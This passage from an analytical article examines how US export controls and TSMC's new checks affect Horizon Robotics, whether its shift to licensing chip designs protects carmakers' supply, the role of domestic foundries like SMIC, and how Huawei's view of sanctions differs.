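Yu also argued that nobody else in the industry has such a wide range of chips that can substitute for one another. Horizon's chips do range from the old Journey 2 to the Starry 6P, but this protects the company less than it might seem to. A carmaker that has tested its braking and steering software on one chip can't switch the same car to another the next month. If the substitute also comes from an advanced process, it needs its own approval from BIS. Horizon has to get half a dozen chips approved, compared with one main chip for Nio.

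网易 still described Horizon's approvals as in progress on 2 December.

### What licensing changes

Yu wrote that Horizon had been preparing for this kind of uncertainty for three years by moving from selling chips to licensing designs. That dates the plan to late 2023, about when BIS tightened its chip controls. It is harder to say whether supply risk was the motive, because Yu had told shareholders in June 2026 that Horizon had always followed the licensing model.

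If a Chinese carmaker licenses Horizon's BPU, builds it into its own chip and sends the design to TSMC, the carmaker becomes the designer. Because its head office is in China, TSMC has to apply the same presumption, and the carmaker needs the same ruling from BIS as Horizon does. A carmaker that, unlike Nio, had not planned for this would start later than Horizon.

A foreign partner does not necessarily help either. Horizon's joint venture with Volkswagen has a German majority owner, but it is based in China, and BIS considers the designer's location as well as its parent's. A carmaker that designs its chips in Germany or Japan can apply for approved status and then vouch for the chips itself, so licensing gives such customers a route that Horizon can't use. TSMC's new checks on shareholders and intermediaries suggest that it would look closely at how much of the design work Horizon had done.

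The remaining option is a Chinese factory. Yu revealingly said that customers can use TSMC, Samsung, or *even* (甚至) domestic foundries. SMIC, China's largest foundry, has made 7-nanometre-class chips for Huawei since 2023 without the most advanced lithography machines, which it cannot buy. That might do for a Journey 6, but not for the 5-nanometre Starry as Horizon has designed it. A source told Reuters that some Chinese AI-chip designers were using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November. They now need another manufacturer, which is why Caixin expected Chinese chip factories and equipment makers to gain from the rule. The extra orders will eventually pay for more capacity, but over the next year they will lengthen the queue for the same machines, and a carmaker with a licence from Horizon has no obvious claim to priority.

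Yu countered that chips that customers developed from Horizon's designs are still shipping, and he credited the licensing model. He named no customer, chip or factory, so his post does not establish why the chips are still shipping. The customer might already have a classification ruling, or the chips might use an older process that the presumption does not cover or come from stock. Licensing itself would have kept the supply going only if the customer is an approved foreign designer or has its chips made in China.

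Licensing clearly moves the risk from Horizon to the carmaker, which has to hold the stock and win the approval. If no chip is ever made, Horizon loses only the royalties. Yu's claim that licensing makes Horizon's *business model* more resilient is right, taken literally, but licensing doesn't necessarily make a customer's production line any safer.

### Huawei's view of the controls

Huawei's leaders have talked about American controls very differently. In March 2023 Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said that China's chip industry would be reborn under US sanctions and become strong and self-reliant. In his post, Yu treats the controls as a problem of supply and paperwork to be managed with stock, applications and a change of business model, and he does not suggest that they will help Chinese industry.

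The difference comes from each company's access to foreign foundries. Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, so Huawei had to put its money and engineers into Chinese manufacturing, and it has every reason to say that this is working. Horizon still hopes to keep its foreign foundries. It would be awkward for Yu to claim during an application that the controls had backfired, and for now the claim would not be true of his company.

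The evidence for Xu's prediction is mixed. SMIC made 7-nanometre chips for Huawei sooner than many people outside China expected, and Huawei became a large captive customer for SMIC after losing access to TSMC. But Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the *People's Daily* in June 2025 that the company's chips were still a generation behind American ones. He said Huawei makes up for this by linking many chips together. That is possible in a data centre with cheap electricity, but a car can carry only two or perhaps four driving chips before cost and power use become a problem, so Horizon has much less room to make up for an older process by adding chips.
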